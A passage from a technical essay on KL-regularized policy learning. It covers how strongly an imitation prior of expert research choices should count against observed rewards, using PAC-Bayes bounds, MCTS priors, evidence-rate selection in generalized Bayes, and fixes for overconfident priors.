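The distribution that minimizes the right-hand side is π0 tilted by exp(−λ × average loss). This is the target distribution of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, with β equal to 1/λ.

A larger λ reduces the penalty for moving away from the prior but increases λ/(8n), the term that allows for luck in the observed outcomes. If λ is proportional to n, as in the 1/n rule, that term does not shrink as outcomes accumulate. If λ is proportional to √n, both the penalty and the luck term shrink as 1/√n. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) states its bound with λ = √n and notes that the bound then converges to the true expected loss.

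For a policy that always picks x, the KL divergence is ln(1/π0(x)), so the prior enters this bound as it does the regret bound. With 100 outcomes and 95% confidence, the best λ for direction C is about 69, and C's expected loss is at most 0.17 above its observed average. For A the margin is 0.13. These values of λ depend on which option turns out best, but Alquier points out that using the data to choose λ would invalidate the bound, so developers have to choose it beforehand or use more elaborate bounds.

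The table compares the coefficient on the average reward under the three approaches. The two worst-case rules use the values that suit direction C.

| Rule | 10 outcomes | 100 outcomes | 10,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes, labels wrong 25% of the time | 0.091 | 0.0091 | 0.00009 |
| Exponential weights | 0.065 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| PAC-Bayes, 95% confidence | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.0014 |

After ten outcomes, the worst-case rules put *less* weight on the prior than Bayes' rule does. This doesn't justify trusting ten outcomes so much, because the PAC-Bayes margin for C is about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the guarantee nearly empty. Alquier warns that if a bound is loose, the λ that minimizes it will probably not work well in practice.

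At 100 outcomes, the rules differ by a factor of about two, which is less than the effect of changing the assumed error rate from 25% to 5%. A group with a few dozen finished projects should therefore worry more about how reliable its outcomes are than about which rule to use. At 10,000 outcomes, the rules differ by more than a factor of 15, so the choice matters a great deal.

The 1/n rate can also hold without a correct noise model. Alquier describes a Bernstein condition under which the penalty from the prior falls as KL/n. The condition is roughly that any option nearly as good as the best must also have nearly the same losses on individual outcomes. It always holds for a finite set of options with a clear gap between the best and the rest, but the constant grows as the gap shrinks. The slower rate is therefore most appropriate when two research directions have almost equal merit.

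### Policy priors in tree search

Game-playing programs supply a practical example of a learned prior that gives way to evidence. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, Go and shogi, uses a neural network to assign each legal move a prior probability, π0(a). It then simulates possible continuations and keeps two numbers for each move, its average value Q(a) and the number of visits n(a). Each new simulation follows the move with the highest

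Q(a) + c × π0(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

where N is the number of simulations so far and c is a constant. The second term favors moves that the network likes and the search has rarely visited.

AlphaZero's designers arrived at this formula by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the resulting shares of visits approximate the policy that maximizes

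E[Q] − λ_N × KL(π0‖π), where λ_N = c × √N / (K + N)

and K is the number of moves. For large N, the coefficient falls as 1/√N. With three moves and c = 1, it is 0.097 after 100 simulations and 0.010 after 10,000. If the optimal policy stayed constant during the search, the visit shares would be within 0.02 of it after 100 simulations.

The KL divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the usual penalty in RLHF. It averages over the prior's choices instead of the new policy's. The solution is no longer an exponential tilt but

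π(a) = λ_N × π0(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the research example with a coefficient of 0.1, this gives A 10%, B 6% and C 84%, compared with 1%, 8% and 91% under the exponential tilt. An option with a low value loses probability much more slowly, because the penalty becomes infinite if the new policy abandons anything that the prior supports.

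Grill and colleagues say in a footnote that "prior" follows AlphaZero's terminology and is unrelated to Bayesian statistics. They suggest that similar choices in bandit algorithms may justify the 1/√N rate, which places it with the worst-case methods. Simulations also differ from real outcomes because many of them end in a position that the same neural network evaluates, so their errors are probably correlated.

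Using the exact solution in place of visit counts improved a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with five simulations per step, the modified version learned faster and reached a clearly higher score. With 50 simulations, the difference was small. Five visits spread over as many as 18 actions can produce only a few crude policies, while the exact solution can use the same values to produce any probabilities.

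*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) uses the exact solution at every position in the tree, with a coefficient of C/√N. In one of its examples, moving left gives a reward of 1, while moving right leads to a second choice, between rewards of −3 and 2. The prior is uniform and the search is allowed 1,003 simulations. At the second choice, the formula assigns 99.6% probability to the reward of 2, which makes moving right worth about 1.98. At the first choice, it then assigns 98.4% to moving right. Averaging the second choice's rewards under the prior would have given −0.5 and favored moving left.

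The method allocates simulations according to the prior and does not adapt to their results. This wastes some simulations but lets the computer process them in large batches. On Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, networks trained this way took about a third of the time to match the quality of networks trained with the standard search.

The square root is partly due to noise. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025) derives search rules that account for how much each action's results vary. One of these rules corresponds to an objective with two penalties. The first scales with the standard deviation of each action's results, and its coefficient falls as 1/√N. The second falls as (log N)/N. If an action always gives the same result, its part of the first penalty vanishes, leaving a rate close to 1/N. The variance-aware rules matched or outperformed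 their standard counterparts across several benchmarks.

*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another follow-up, trains an agent for two-player games without the search, using a neural network that estimates the value of each action directly.

### Different numbers of outcomes for different options

Every rule so far uses one coefficient for all options, although the experts' projects include 70 in A and only five in C. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, derive a separate coefficient for each option. They start from the generalized Bayesian framework of Bissiri and colleagues and treat each option's estimated advantage, its reward minus the current policy's average, as a noisy measurement. After some approximations, the best policy is an exponential tilt by the advantages, with a coefficient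 for each option of

β × (τ² + σ²)/τ²

Here τ² is the variance of the true advantages under the prior, and σ² is the variance of the error in that option's estimate. If σ² is inversely proportional to the number of outcomes n, the coefficient becomes β × (1 + m/n), where m is a number of pseudo-outcomes equal to the noise variance of a single outcome divided by τ². Using the larger coefficient is the same as multiplying the estimated advantage by n/(n + m) and then tilting with the ordinary β.

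Suppose m is 20 in the research example, and ignore the uncertainty in the average. The experts' average reward is 0.31, so the advantages are −0.11 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.59 for C. A has 70 projects, B has 25 and C has five, so the factors n/(n + m) are 0.78, 0.56 and 0.20. Multiplying by its factor shrinks C's advantage from 0.59 to 0.12.

| Policy at β = 0.1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
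| Tilt that ignores the number of projects | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Adjusted, with 70, 25 and 5 projects | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Adjusted, with 700, 250 and 50 projects | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

With the original 100 projects, B becomes the favorite because its results are better than A's and more numerous than C's. As C's results accumulate, it becomes the favorite. K-learning's exploration bonus would instead have raised C's estimate.

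As outcomes accumulate, the adjusted coefficient falls toward β, because the part due to uncertainty shrinks as 1/n. The remaining β is a fixed preference for staying near the current policy. Oren and colleagues apply the update repeatedly, with each new policy as the next reference, so this preference slows the learner without keeping it near its starting point.

Adding the method to Gumbel AlphaZero, a newer version of AlphaZero that uses an exponential tilt, raised its playing strength in 9×9 Go by an average of 108 Elo points, equivalent to scoring about 65% against the original. With an extra network output that predicts the value of each move, the lead grew to 277 points, or a score of about 83%. The original program already uses something close to the 1/n rule, because the inverse of its coefficient grows linearly with the number of visits to the most-visited move. Since both programs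 lower the coefficient as visits accumulate, these results mainly support keeping a separate count for each option.

### Counting the same outcomes more than once

All of these rules depend on n, the number of distinct outcomes. Training can inflate that number without anybody intending it. This happens when developers make the trained model the new reference policy and reuse the same rewards, because the second target is

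π₂(x) ∝ π₁(x) × exp(r(x)/β) ∝ π0(x) × exp(2r(x)/β)

After k rounds of training, the exponent is k × r(x)/β. The evidence counts k times, as if the developers had kept the original reference and divided β by k. In the research example at β = 1, ten rounds of training on a single year's results raise C from 5% to 91%. Ten years of fresh results with the same averages would have the same effect, so developers cannot tell from the final policy alone whether it reflects one year of results used ten times or ten years of results.

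As k grows, the prior loses all influence except in breaking ties. According to *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), keeping the original model as the reference preserves the KL-regularized objective, while replacing the reference at every iteration amounts to optimizing the reward in small steps without the KL penalty.

Developers may still have good reasons to reset the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that keeps the original reference and uses β/i in iteration i. The two have the same optimum if every earlier iteration converged. The schedule did notably better than a fixed β, but resets did better still. The paper's explanation is that resets keep the model near the region where the reward model was found to be accurate in the previous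 iteration. That supports resetting as a way to reach a good policy, but it gives no reason to treat the final probabilities as a posterior based on k times as much data.

Resetting the reference at each iteration is consistent with Bayes' rule if each iteration uses only new outcomes. Keeping the original reference and using all the outcomes so far is also consistent. But resetting the reference while reusing old outcomes counts those outcomes more than once. Suppose a group retrains its model every year on the sum of all rewards to date, with last year's model as the reference. After ten years, the first year's outcomes have counted ten times, the second year's nine times, and so on. Ten years of evidence then have the weight of 55 years, and the oldest outcomes, which are probably the least relevant, have the most influence.

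The experts' policy can introduce the same error before training begins. If the experts moved towards B because they had seen projects in B succeed, their 25% already reflects those successes. Using the same projects as outcome evidence counts them again. To avoid this, developers would need to learn the prior from choices that experts made before the results were known, which requires dates for both the choices and the results.

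## Estimating the weight of evidence from data

The rules for lowering β need a starting value, such as the coefficient that suits one round of outcomes or the error rate of a label. Rewards do not provide that value. Statisticians have the same problem with the evidence rate of a Gibbs posterior, which corresponds to 1/β. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tests four ways of estimating this rate.

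These methods have different goals, and a rate that gives good predictions may give unreliable intervals. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) therefore recommends asking what property a chosen rate is supposed to provide.

### A case with a known answer

Suppose a group wants to estimate a direction's average reward, θ, from n projects. It uses (r − θ)²/2 as the loss for a project with reward r, and starts with a flat prior. The Gibbs posterior is then a normal distribution centred on the observed average, with variance 1/(wn), where w is the evidence rate. If individual rewards have variance v, the observed average varies from one sample of projects to another with variance v/n. The posterior's width matches this real uncertainty when

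w = 1/v

The rate should be 4 if rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.25 if they have a standard deviation of 2. In the second case, a rate of 1 would make the posterior half as wide as it should be. A 95% credible interval, which holds the middle 95% of the posterior probability, would then have a coverage of only 67%, meaning that it would contain the true average 67% of the time.

*Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (Syring and Martin, 2015) uses a similar example, where the right rate is the model's assumed variance divided by the actual variance. Other losses rarely give such a simple formula.

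### Four ways to set the rate

SafeBayes chooses the rate by prediction. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, used it to repair a failure of ordinary Bayesian regression. Their model assumed equally noisy data everywhere, but the noise actually varied, and as the sample grew the posterior favored ever more complicated models. SafeBayes needs a prior, a loss, the outcomes in order and a list of candidate rates. For each rate, it does the following:

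1. Compute the posterior from the outcomes so far.
2. Calculate the loss of each possible θ on the next outcome, and average these losses using the posterior probabilities.
3. Move on to the next outcome, and add up the averages.

SafeBayes then returns the rate with the smallest total loss. Averaging the losses is different from scoring the average prediction. Suppose the posterior is evenly split between a rule that gives a project a 90% chance of success and one that gives it 10%. Their average prediction is 50%, which has a log loss of 0.69 nats whether the project succeeds or fails. But if the project succeeds, the two rules have losses of 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. SafeBayes therefore penalizes a posterior that spreads its probability over rules that disagree, even when their average predicts well.

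Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, match the expected gain in information instead. Their method takes a prior, a probability model and the data. It measures how far a single observation moves the posterior from the prior, using the squared difference between the slopes of their log densities. An evidence rate of w multiplies this gain by w². They choose w so that the average gain on the real data equals the gain that ordinary Bayes would expect if the model were true:

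w = √(expected gain under the fitted model / average gain on the real data)

In one example, they fit a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, to 1,000 counts drawn from a distribution with a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 14.44. With their prior, the formula gives a rate of about 0.68. This is lower than 1, as it should be, but reliable intervals for the mean would require a rate of 3.33/14.44, or about 0.23. At 0.68, a 95% interval would contain the true mean only about three-quarters of the time. The rate also depends on the prior, and for many common models a very wide prior pushes it towards 1 even if the model fits badly.

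Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, need only a loss and the data. They give the outcomes random weights, find the θ that minimizes the weighted loss, and repeat this many times. The spread of the answers shows how much the estimate depends on which outcomes happened to occur. They then choose the rate at which the Gibbs posterior would have the same spread in a large sample. For a single unknown, this is

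w = curvature of the average loss at its minimum / variance of the individual losses' slopes there

For the average reward above, the curvature is 1 and the slopes have variance v, so this gives the correct rate, 1/v. With several unknowns, a single rate has to match their combined spread, and it may be wrong for each of them individually.

Syring and Martin tune the rate until the credible regions have the coverage they are supposed to have. The inputs are a prior, a loss, the data, and a target such as 95%. The method works as follows:

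1. Draw a few hundred new data sets by sampling from the observed outcomes with replacement.
2. Compute a 95% credible region from each one at the current rate.
3. Count how many of these regions contain the estimate from the original data, which stands in for the unknown truth.
4. Lower the rate if the proportion is below 95%, raise it if it is above, and repeat.

If a rate of 1 gives 80% coverage, for instance, the first step lowers the rate to 0.85, and later steps are smaller. Martin and Syring report that 200 to 300 data sets and 10 to 20 repetitions work well in practice, which still requires computing thousands of posteriors.

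One of Syring and Martin's examples used a simplified likelihood that treated every pair of observations as independent, in effect counting each observation many times. Tuning the rate for coverage gave a value of 0.015. The corrected posterior matched the exact one for the mean but was slightly too wide for the variance, because changing the rate can widen a posterior without correcting its shape.

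### How the methods compared

Wu and Martin began with normally distributed data and a model that assumed the wrong variance. All four methods did well when the error was small. As it grew, coverage fell well below 95% for SafeBayes and for matching information gain, but stayed close to 95% for the other two methods.

They then simulated regressions with four unknown coefficients, in which the amount of noise depended on one of the predictors. The table shows the results for the most severe version, with 1,000 simulated data sets for each sample size.

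| Method | Average rate, n = 100 | Coverage | Average rate, n = 400 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Matching information gain | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Matching asymptotic information | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |
| Coverage tuning | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |

Matching asymptotic information relies on a large-sample approximation. It improved with more data here but remained far from the target. The other three methods all had coverage close to 95% when the only problem was occasional extreme errors.

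None of them worked when the model was badly wrong about the quantity of interest. Wu and Martin used a logistic regression with the wrong shape to estimate the smallest change in a measurement, such as blood pressure, at which patients feel that a treatment has helped. In the most severe version, coverage fell from 73–75% with 100 patients to 23–29% with 400. The estimates were converging on the wrong value, and the evidence rate mainly affects the width of the posterior, not its centre.

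Replacing the regression with a Gibbs posterior solved this problem. The loss was 1 for each patient whom a proposed cutoff misclassified and 0 for the others. This loss has no useful slope, so Wu and Martin compared only coverage tuning and SafeBayes. Here are the results for the mildest version, from 500 data sets per sample size.

| Patients | Rate from coverage tuning | Coverage | Rate from SafeBayes | Coverage |
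|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 95% | 0.98 | 81% |
| 200 | 0.40 | 93% | 0.99 | 70% |
| 400 | 0.29 | 95% | 0.98 | 59% |

Across the three versions, coverage was 93% to 97% with coverage tuning and 59% to 83% with SafeBayes, which set the rate too high. But in the two harder versions, SafeBayes estimated the cutoff more accurately. With 400 patients in the hardest version, its mean squared error was less than half that of coverage tuning. Someone who only wanted a good estimate would have had reason to prefer SafeBayes.

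The tuned rates are also evidence about how quickly β should fall as n grows. The weight on the average loss is the rate times n. In the table, this weight rises from about 50 to 117 as the number of patients quadruples, a factor of 2.4. The 1/n rule would have multiplied it by 4 and the square-root rule by 2, so coverage tuning came closer to the square-root rule here.

In *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, Tanaka (2026) ran a newer comparison with sample sizes of 100 to 800. Coverage tuning again did well, with 91% to 97% coverage across four designs. SafeBayes had 51% to 54% coverage in a regression with constant noise, where the right learning rate was 1, and 25% to 31% when the noise varied. Tanaka let every method search rates up to 10, whereas Wu and Martin had described SafeBayes as searching only up to 1.

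The way SafeBayes averages losses probably explains this. With a squared-error loss, the average loss over the posterior is the loss at the posterior mean plus a term proportional to the posterior variance. A higher learning rate shrinks the variance and, if the prior is weak, barely moves the mean. SafeBayes can therefore keep lowering this average loss by making the posterior narrower than it should be.

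Tanaka's own method replaces the repeated resampling with a calculation. It uses one set of posterior samples to estimate how much the posterior mean would vary with different data, then adjusts the rate so that the posterior variance matches. It needs two posterior computations, while coverage tuning needs roughly 1,000 to 10,000. Its coverage was 90% to 96%. But it sets the rate for one chosen quantity. In the regression with varying noise, matching asymptotic information for all the coefficients together gave only 54% to 68% coverage for the coefficient of interest. A single β for a policy could similarly give reliable odds between A and B but unreliable odds between A and C.

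### Inferring the rate from held-out data

A simpler option is to hold out some data and choose the rate that best predicts them, as *Generative Regression with IQ-BART* (2025) suggests. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) goes further and infers a probability distribution over rates.

One method splits the data into a training set and a calibration set. For each candidate rate, it computes the Gibbs posterior from the training set and the probability that this posterior assigns to the calibration set. It then uses that probability as the rate's likelihood and combines it with a prior over rates. This avoids the objection that the data carry no information about the rate, because the calibration set tests how well each rate's posterior predicts data that weren't used to compute it. After a rate is chosen, the method recomputes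 the posterior from all the data.

One way to score the calibration data is to predict each observation separately and multiply the probabilities, which favors rates that predict well. Each new observation adds information about the best rate, so the uncertainty about it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. Another way is to predict all the observations jointly, which favors rates whose posterior gives high probability to the best value of θ. More calibration data locate that value more precisely, but there is still only one posterior to compare with it, so some uncertainty about the rate always remains.

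The best rate can also be extreme. In a simple normal model, Lee and colleagues show that it is zero, which means ignoring the training data, if the training average happens to be far from the truth. Under separate prediction, it can be infinite, which means ignoring the prior, if the training average happens to be close to the truth and the model assumes too much noise. A rate chosen this way therefore depends partly on chance in the training sample.

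Their largest test grouped uses of words such as "bank" and "bug" by meaning, in English texts from 1810 to 2010. For "bank", the estimated rates were about 0.25, and rates between 0.2 and 0.3 gave groupings at least as accurate as those from ordinary Bayes in all five subsets of the data. The estimates ranged from 0.2 to 0.4 depending on the share of data used for calibration. For "bug", the estimated rate of 0.3 gave an error score of 0.330, worse than the 0.300 for ordinary Bayes. A rate of 0.4 would have given 0.265.

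### Choosing β for a policy

Some of these methods do not carry over to a policy. Matching information gain or asymptotic information requires a differentiable loss, and a loss over discrete directions such as A and B is not differentiable. Coverage tuning could use the smallest set of directions containing at least 95% of the probability, but with three directions this set can change only by a whole direction at a time, so it may never have the right coverage. Held-out prediction works better because it only requires the policy to assign a probability to each result.

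A policy assigns probabilities to choices, so we first have to decide what it is predicting. Suppose a funder has records of 40 past choices between two research directions. In each case, experts picked direction X 80% of the time, but early projects had an average reward 0.3 higher in direction Y. Many later projects, which the funder keeps out of the update, then showed which direction was better. We can read the updated policy's probability of choosing Y as its prediction that Y will turn out better. Its log-odds are

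−ln 4 + 0.3/β

Suppose Y turned out better in 20 of the 40 cases. We score each value of β by the average log probability that the policy assigned to the direction that turned out better. Scores closer to zero are better.

| β | Probability of Y | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.20 | −0.92 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | −0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | −0.99 |
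| 0.04 | 0.998 | −3.06 |

The best β is 0.3/ln 4, or about 0.22, where the policy gives Y a probability of exactly 50%. At 0.1, the policy's predictions are worse than those the experts made without seeing any outcomes, and at 0.04 they are far worse. The best β would have been 0.12 if Y had been better in 30 cases, and infinite if Y had been better in only eight, because the experts' 80% would already have been right.

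In real records, the experts' preferences and the reward differences would vary from case to case. The funder can then estimate β with a logistic regression that multiplies the reward difference by 1/β, the only unknown, and adds the experts' log-odds unchanged. If the number of early projects also varies, the funder should use total rewards instead of averages.

The funder needs a scoring rule that depends on the probabilities themselves, such as the log score. Counting correct picks would not work, because every β above 0.22 makes X the favorite, every β below it makes Y the favorite, and each pick is right in 20 of the 40 cases.

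The later results also have to be reliable. If each verdict came from comparing one later project in each direction, the policy would learn to predict which project wins, which depends partly on luck. Those predictions would be useful for forecasting individual projects, but they would not measure how sure we should be that one direction is better.

A poor prior can also distort the estimate. Suppose X was better in only 60% of cases and the early projects were worthless as evidence. The best β would still be about 0.31, because weighting the early projects would happen to correct the experts' exaggerated preference for X. Barlas and colleagues note that a poor prior may call for a higher evidence rate when data are scarce. The funder would need cases where the early projects favored different directions or neither to separate the two effects.

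With 40 independent cases, a rough 95% range for β runs from 0.15 to 0.39. With only ten cases, split five to five, it runs from 0.11 to 2.0. Across that range, the same early results could justify giving Y any probability from 22% to 78%, so the data would hardly restrict the policy. Correlated verdicts would reduce the information further, and with a correlation of 0.1, the 40 cases would be worth only about eight independent ones.

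Slow outcomes make it hard to collect enough cases. A funder that made four such choices a year, and waited three years for each outcome, would need 13 years to collect 40. By then the experts and the field would have changed, and the old β might no longer fit. The funder would also never learn many of the outcomes, because once it rejects a direction there may be no later projects in it. Pooling records from many funders would help only if their rewards are on the same scale and their early results are about equally reliable.

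Wu and Martin, Tanaka, and Lee and colleagues all tested their methods on statistical models, not on policies learned from people. Their results support checking an evidence rate against data but do not show how well a β chosen this way would work for research judgment.

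## When the human prior is more confident than it should be

A prior can also be too strong for any plausible outcomes to change. By the log-odds formula, C overtakes A only if its reward advantage exceeds β times the experts' preference for A in nats:

r(C) − r(A) > β × ln[π0(A)/π0(C)]

For the experts' policy, this threshold is 1.32 at β = 0.5 and 0.26 at β = 0.1, as calculated earlier. C's actual advantage is 0.7, so it exceeds the threshold only at β = 0.1.

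With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible advantage is 1, so outcomes can overturn the prior's preferences only when their odds are below exp(1/β). That limit is 7.4 to 1 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. A model trained to imitate experts can easily exceed even the higher limit. If the model gave C a probability of one in a million instead of 5%, C would need an advantage of 1.35 at β = 0.1, which is above the maximum of 1.

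A high threshold is appropriate if the experts have good reason to be confident. But the way developers built the prior can also produce an extreme probability, even if no expert holds such a strong opinion.

### Options that experts never chose

If π0(C) is exactly zero, the threshold is infinite. An estimate of π0(C) can be zero by chance when the record of expert decisions is short. If experts pick C 5% of the time, a record of 20 decisions has a 36% chance of containing no C, and a model that copies the observed frequencies would then rule C out permanently. An option that experts pick 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being missing from a record of 100 decisions.

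Neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, because their last step converts scores into positive probabilities. However, imitation training keeps lowering the probability of anything absent from the records, and one in a million is already low enough to have the same effect as zero.

A simple fix is to mix the prior with a small share of a broader distribution. Suppose the copied policy gives A 74%, B 26% and C nothing. If developers mix 97% of this policy with 3% of a uniform one, C gets 1% and A about 73%. At β = 0.1, C then needs an advantage of 0.43 over A to become as likely as A, and it has that. The 3% represents the developers' estimate of how often experts overlook something worth doing. For a language model, a uniform distribution over texts would be useless, since nearly all possible texts are gibberish. Developers could instead mix in the model as it was before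 it learned from the experts, or a policy that picks evenly from a list of known directions.

### False certainty in unfamiliar situations

Imitation can also make a model most certain where it has the least data. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found this problem in simulated robots, whose actions are continuous. Their neural network takes in the situation and produces a normal distribution over actions, with mean μ0 and variance σ0². Training adjusts the network to make the experts' recorded actions as probable as possible.

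This trains the network to get the variance right in situations that the experts visited, but not elsewhere. In one task, a simulated hand had to open a door. The variance was small along the experts' paths and nearly zero away from them, and it kept shrinking as training went on. It should have been larger away from the paths, because no expert had shown what to do there.

The overturning threshold shows why this matters. Under a normal distribution, the mean is more probable than an action at distance d from it by d²/(2σ0²) nats. The more distant action therefore needs an extra reward of

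β × d²/(2σ0²)

to overtake the mean. If the variance falls to a tenth of its former value, the required reward becomes ten times as large, although nobody has learned anything new about the action.

Small variances also disrupt training. The penalty pulls the policy towards μ0 with a force proportional to the slope of ln π0, which for an action a is

−(a − μ0)/σ0²

For an action 0.1 above the mean of a Gaussian prior, the slope of the prior's log density is 10 in magnitude when the variance is 0.01 and 100 when it is 0.001. Rudner and colleagues prove that the training gradient grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. The policy then moves towards the prior's mean even where that mean is a poor guess.

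One experiment measured this effect by fixing a prior mean that achieved 60% of optimal performance on simulated movement tasks and lowering only the variance, from 0.01 to 0.005 and 0.001. As the variance fell, the KL penalties and gradients became much larger, training became unstable, and rewards dropped. With even smaller variances, the gradients exceeded the largest numbers the program could represent.

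To fix this, they built the prior from a Gaussian process, which keeps a probability distribution over all the functions that could explain the demonstrations. These functions have to agree near the demonstrations but diverge further away, so the variance starts small and grows with distance. The resulting policy imitates the experts in familiar situations and explores more freely elsewhere.

With 25 demonstrations of the door task and a reward only for success, this method reached a stable 90% success rate after 100,000 interactions. AWAC, the best earlier method, needed four times as many interactions, and most of the others learned nothing useful. The Gaussian process also outperformed every other method in the comparison on three movement tasks. On one of them, it did as well with one demonstration as with 15.

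A better mean could have explained these results, so Rudner and colleagues gave several priors the same mean and changed only how they estimated the variance. Following the shared mean alone opened the door about 80% of the time. Training with the Gaussian process's variance raised the success rate to nearly 100%. Training with the neural networks' variances never got above 20%, so their poor variance estimates had made the trained policies much worse than the mean alone.

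Rudner and colleagues tried several simpler repairs that failed, including combining several networks, using a distribution with heavier tails, and rewarding varied actions during imitation. Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 did not help either, because it prevents extreme values without increasing the variance where data are missing. The Gaussian process is slower to run, especially with many demonstrations. A round of training took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 data points, and 47 instead of 12 with 15,000.

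These experiments did not involve language models, but a model that imitates researchers has the same gap in its training. If nearly all the records come from popular fields, the model doesn't learn from them to be less certain about a neglected one. Developers could test for this by leaving whole fields out of the imitation data and checking whether the model is less confident in its choices in those fields.

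### Ideas and their wording

A language model assigns probabilities to texts, whereas experts have opinions about ideas. To get the probability of an idea, we have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that express it:

π0(idea) = Σ π0(text), summed over the texts that express the idea

Suppose a model has ten ways to propose direction A, at 0.07 each, and 100 ways to propose C, at 0.0005 each. The sums are 0.70 and 0.05, the experts' usual figures, so the preference for A over C is 2.64 nats. Comparing one proposal for A with one for C gives odds of 140 to 1, or 4.94 nats. The extra 2.30 nats appear only because there are ten times as many ways to propose C.

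Length has an even larger effect. If each word has a probability of about one in five given the words before it, adding ten words to a proposal makes it about ten million times less probable. The probability of a single text is therefore a very poor measure of confidence in the idea.

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection in *SciPredict* to using token probabilities as a measure of confidence in a claim. They instead asked language models to predict the results of natural science experiments and rate their own confidence. The ratings didn't solve the problem, because the models were right about 20% of the time whatever confidence they reported.

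If the reward depends only on the idea, the exponential tilt multiplies every text that expresses the idea by the same factor. Adding up those texts gives

π*(idea) ∝ π0(idea) × exp(r(idea)/β)

This is the usual formula, with summed probabilities in place of the probabilities of single texts. The overturning threshold should use the sums too.

If the reward also depends on wording, the factor for an idea becomes the average of exp(r/β) over its wordings, which favors ideas that can be phrased in a way the reward model scores highly. For example, suppose half the proposals for C score 0.2 higher than the rest because of their style. At β = 0.1, this multiplies C's weight by 4.2, whereas raising every proposal's score by 0.1, the same average gain, would multiply it by only 2.7.

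The reward for an idea, at least a precise one, seems to depend mainly on the idea itself rather than on how somebody carries it out. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had two language models separately implement the same 66 ideas for improving machine learning systems. In 58 cases the two results differed by less than a quarter of the standard deviation of outcomes on that task, and in 25 of those they were identical. The exceptions were mostly vague ideas that left important choices open, and runs that failed for one model.

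Developers can estimate the sum without listing every wording. They can draw 1,000 proposals from the reference policy, sort them by idea, and count. If C's true probability is 5%, the estimate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points. Estimating the probability of very rare ideas this way would take too many samples. The result also depends on how developers define an idea, because a broad category will have more probability than a narrow one.

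### Flattening the prior

If experts are generally overconfident, developers can weaken all their preferences at once. One way is to add a bonus for entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(x) × ln π(x), which is largest when every option is equally probable. With a bonus of size τ, the objective becomes

E[r] − β × KL(π‖π0) + τ × H(π)

Writing out the KL divergence and the entropy, and collecting the terms that contain ln π, gives

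E[r] + β × Σ π(x) × ln π0(x) − (β + τ) × Σ π(x) × ln π(x)

As in the original proof, we can combine everything into one logarithm:

−(β + τ) × Σ π(x) × ln[π(x) / (π0(x)^(β/(β+τ)) × exp(r(x)/(β+τ)))]

This has the same form as before, so the best policy is

π*(x) ∝ π0(x)^(β/(β+τ)) × exp(r(x)/(β+τ))

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives an equivalent formula by splitting the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights. Its weight on entropy corresponds to β + τ.

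The exponent β/(β+τ) is less than 1, so it flattens the prior. With an exponent of 0.5, odds of 14 to 1 become 3.7 to 1. However, the bonus also weakens the rewards, which we now divide by β + τ instead of β. The log-odds of C against A are

[r(C) − r(A) − β × ln(π0(A)/π0(C))] / (β + τ)

Here τ appears only in the denominator, so it can't change which option is more probable. If A is more probable than C without the bonus, it stays more probable however large the bonus is. To let outcomes outweigh the experts' judgment more easily, developers also have to lower β.

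| β | τ | Exponent on the prior | Advantage C needs over A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.32 | 0.515 | 0.335 | 0.149 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 1.32 | 0.408 | 0.344 | 0.249 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.276 | 0.334 | 0.390 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.201 | 0.322 | 0.476 |

Lowering β to 0.2 reduces the threshold with or without the bonus. Unlike lowering β, the bonus lets developers discount the experts without also treating the outcomes as stronger evidence. A unit of reward still counts as 2 nats in the third row, as in the first. It counts as 5 nats in the last row, which five projects in C may not justify.

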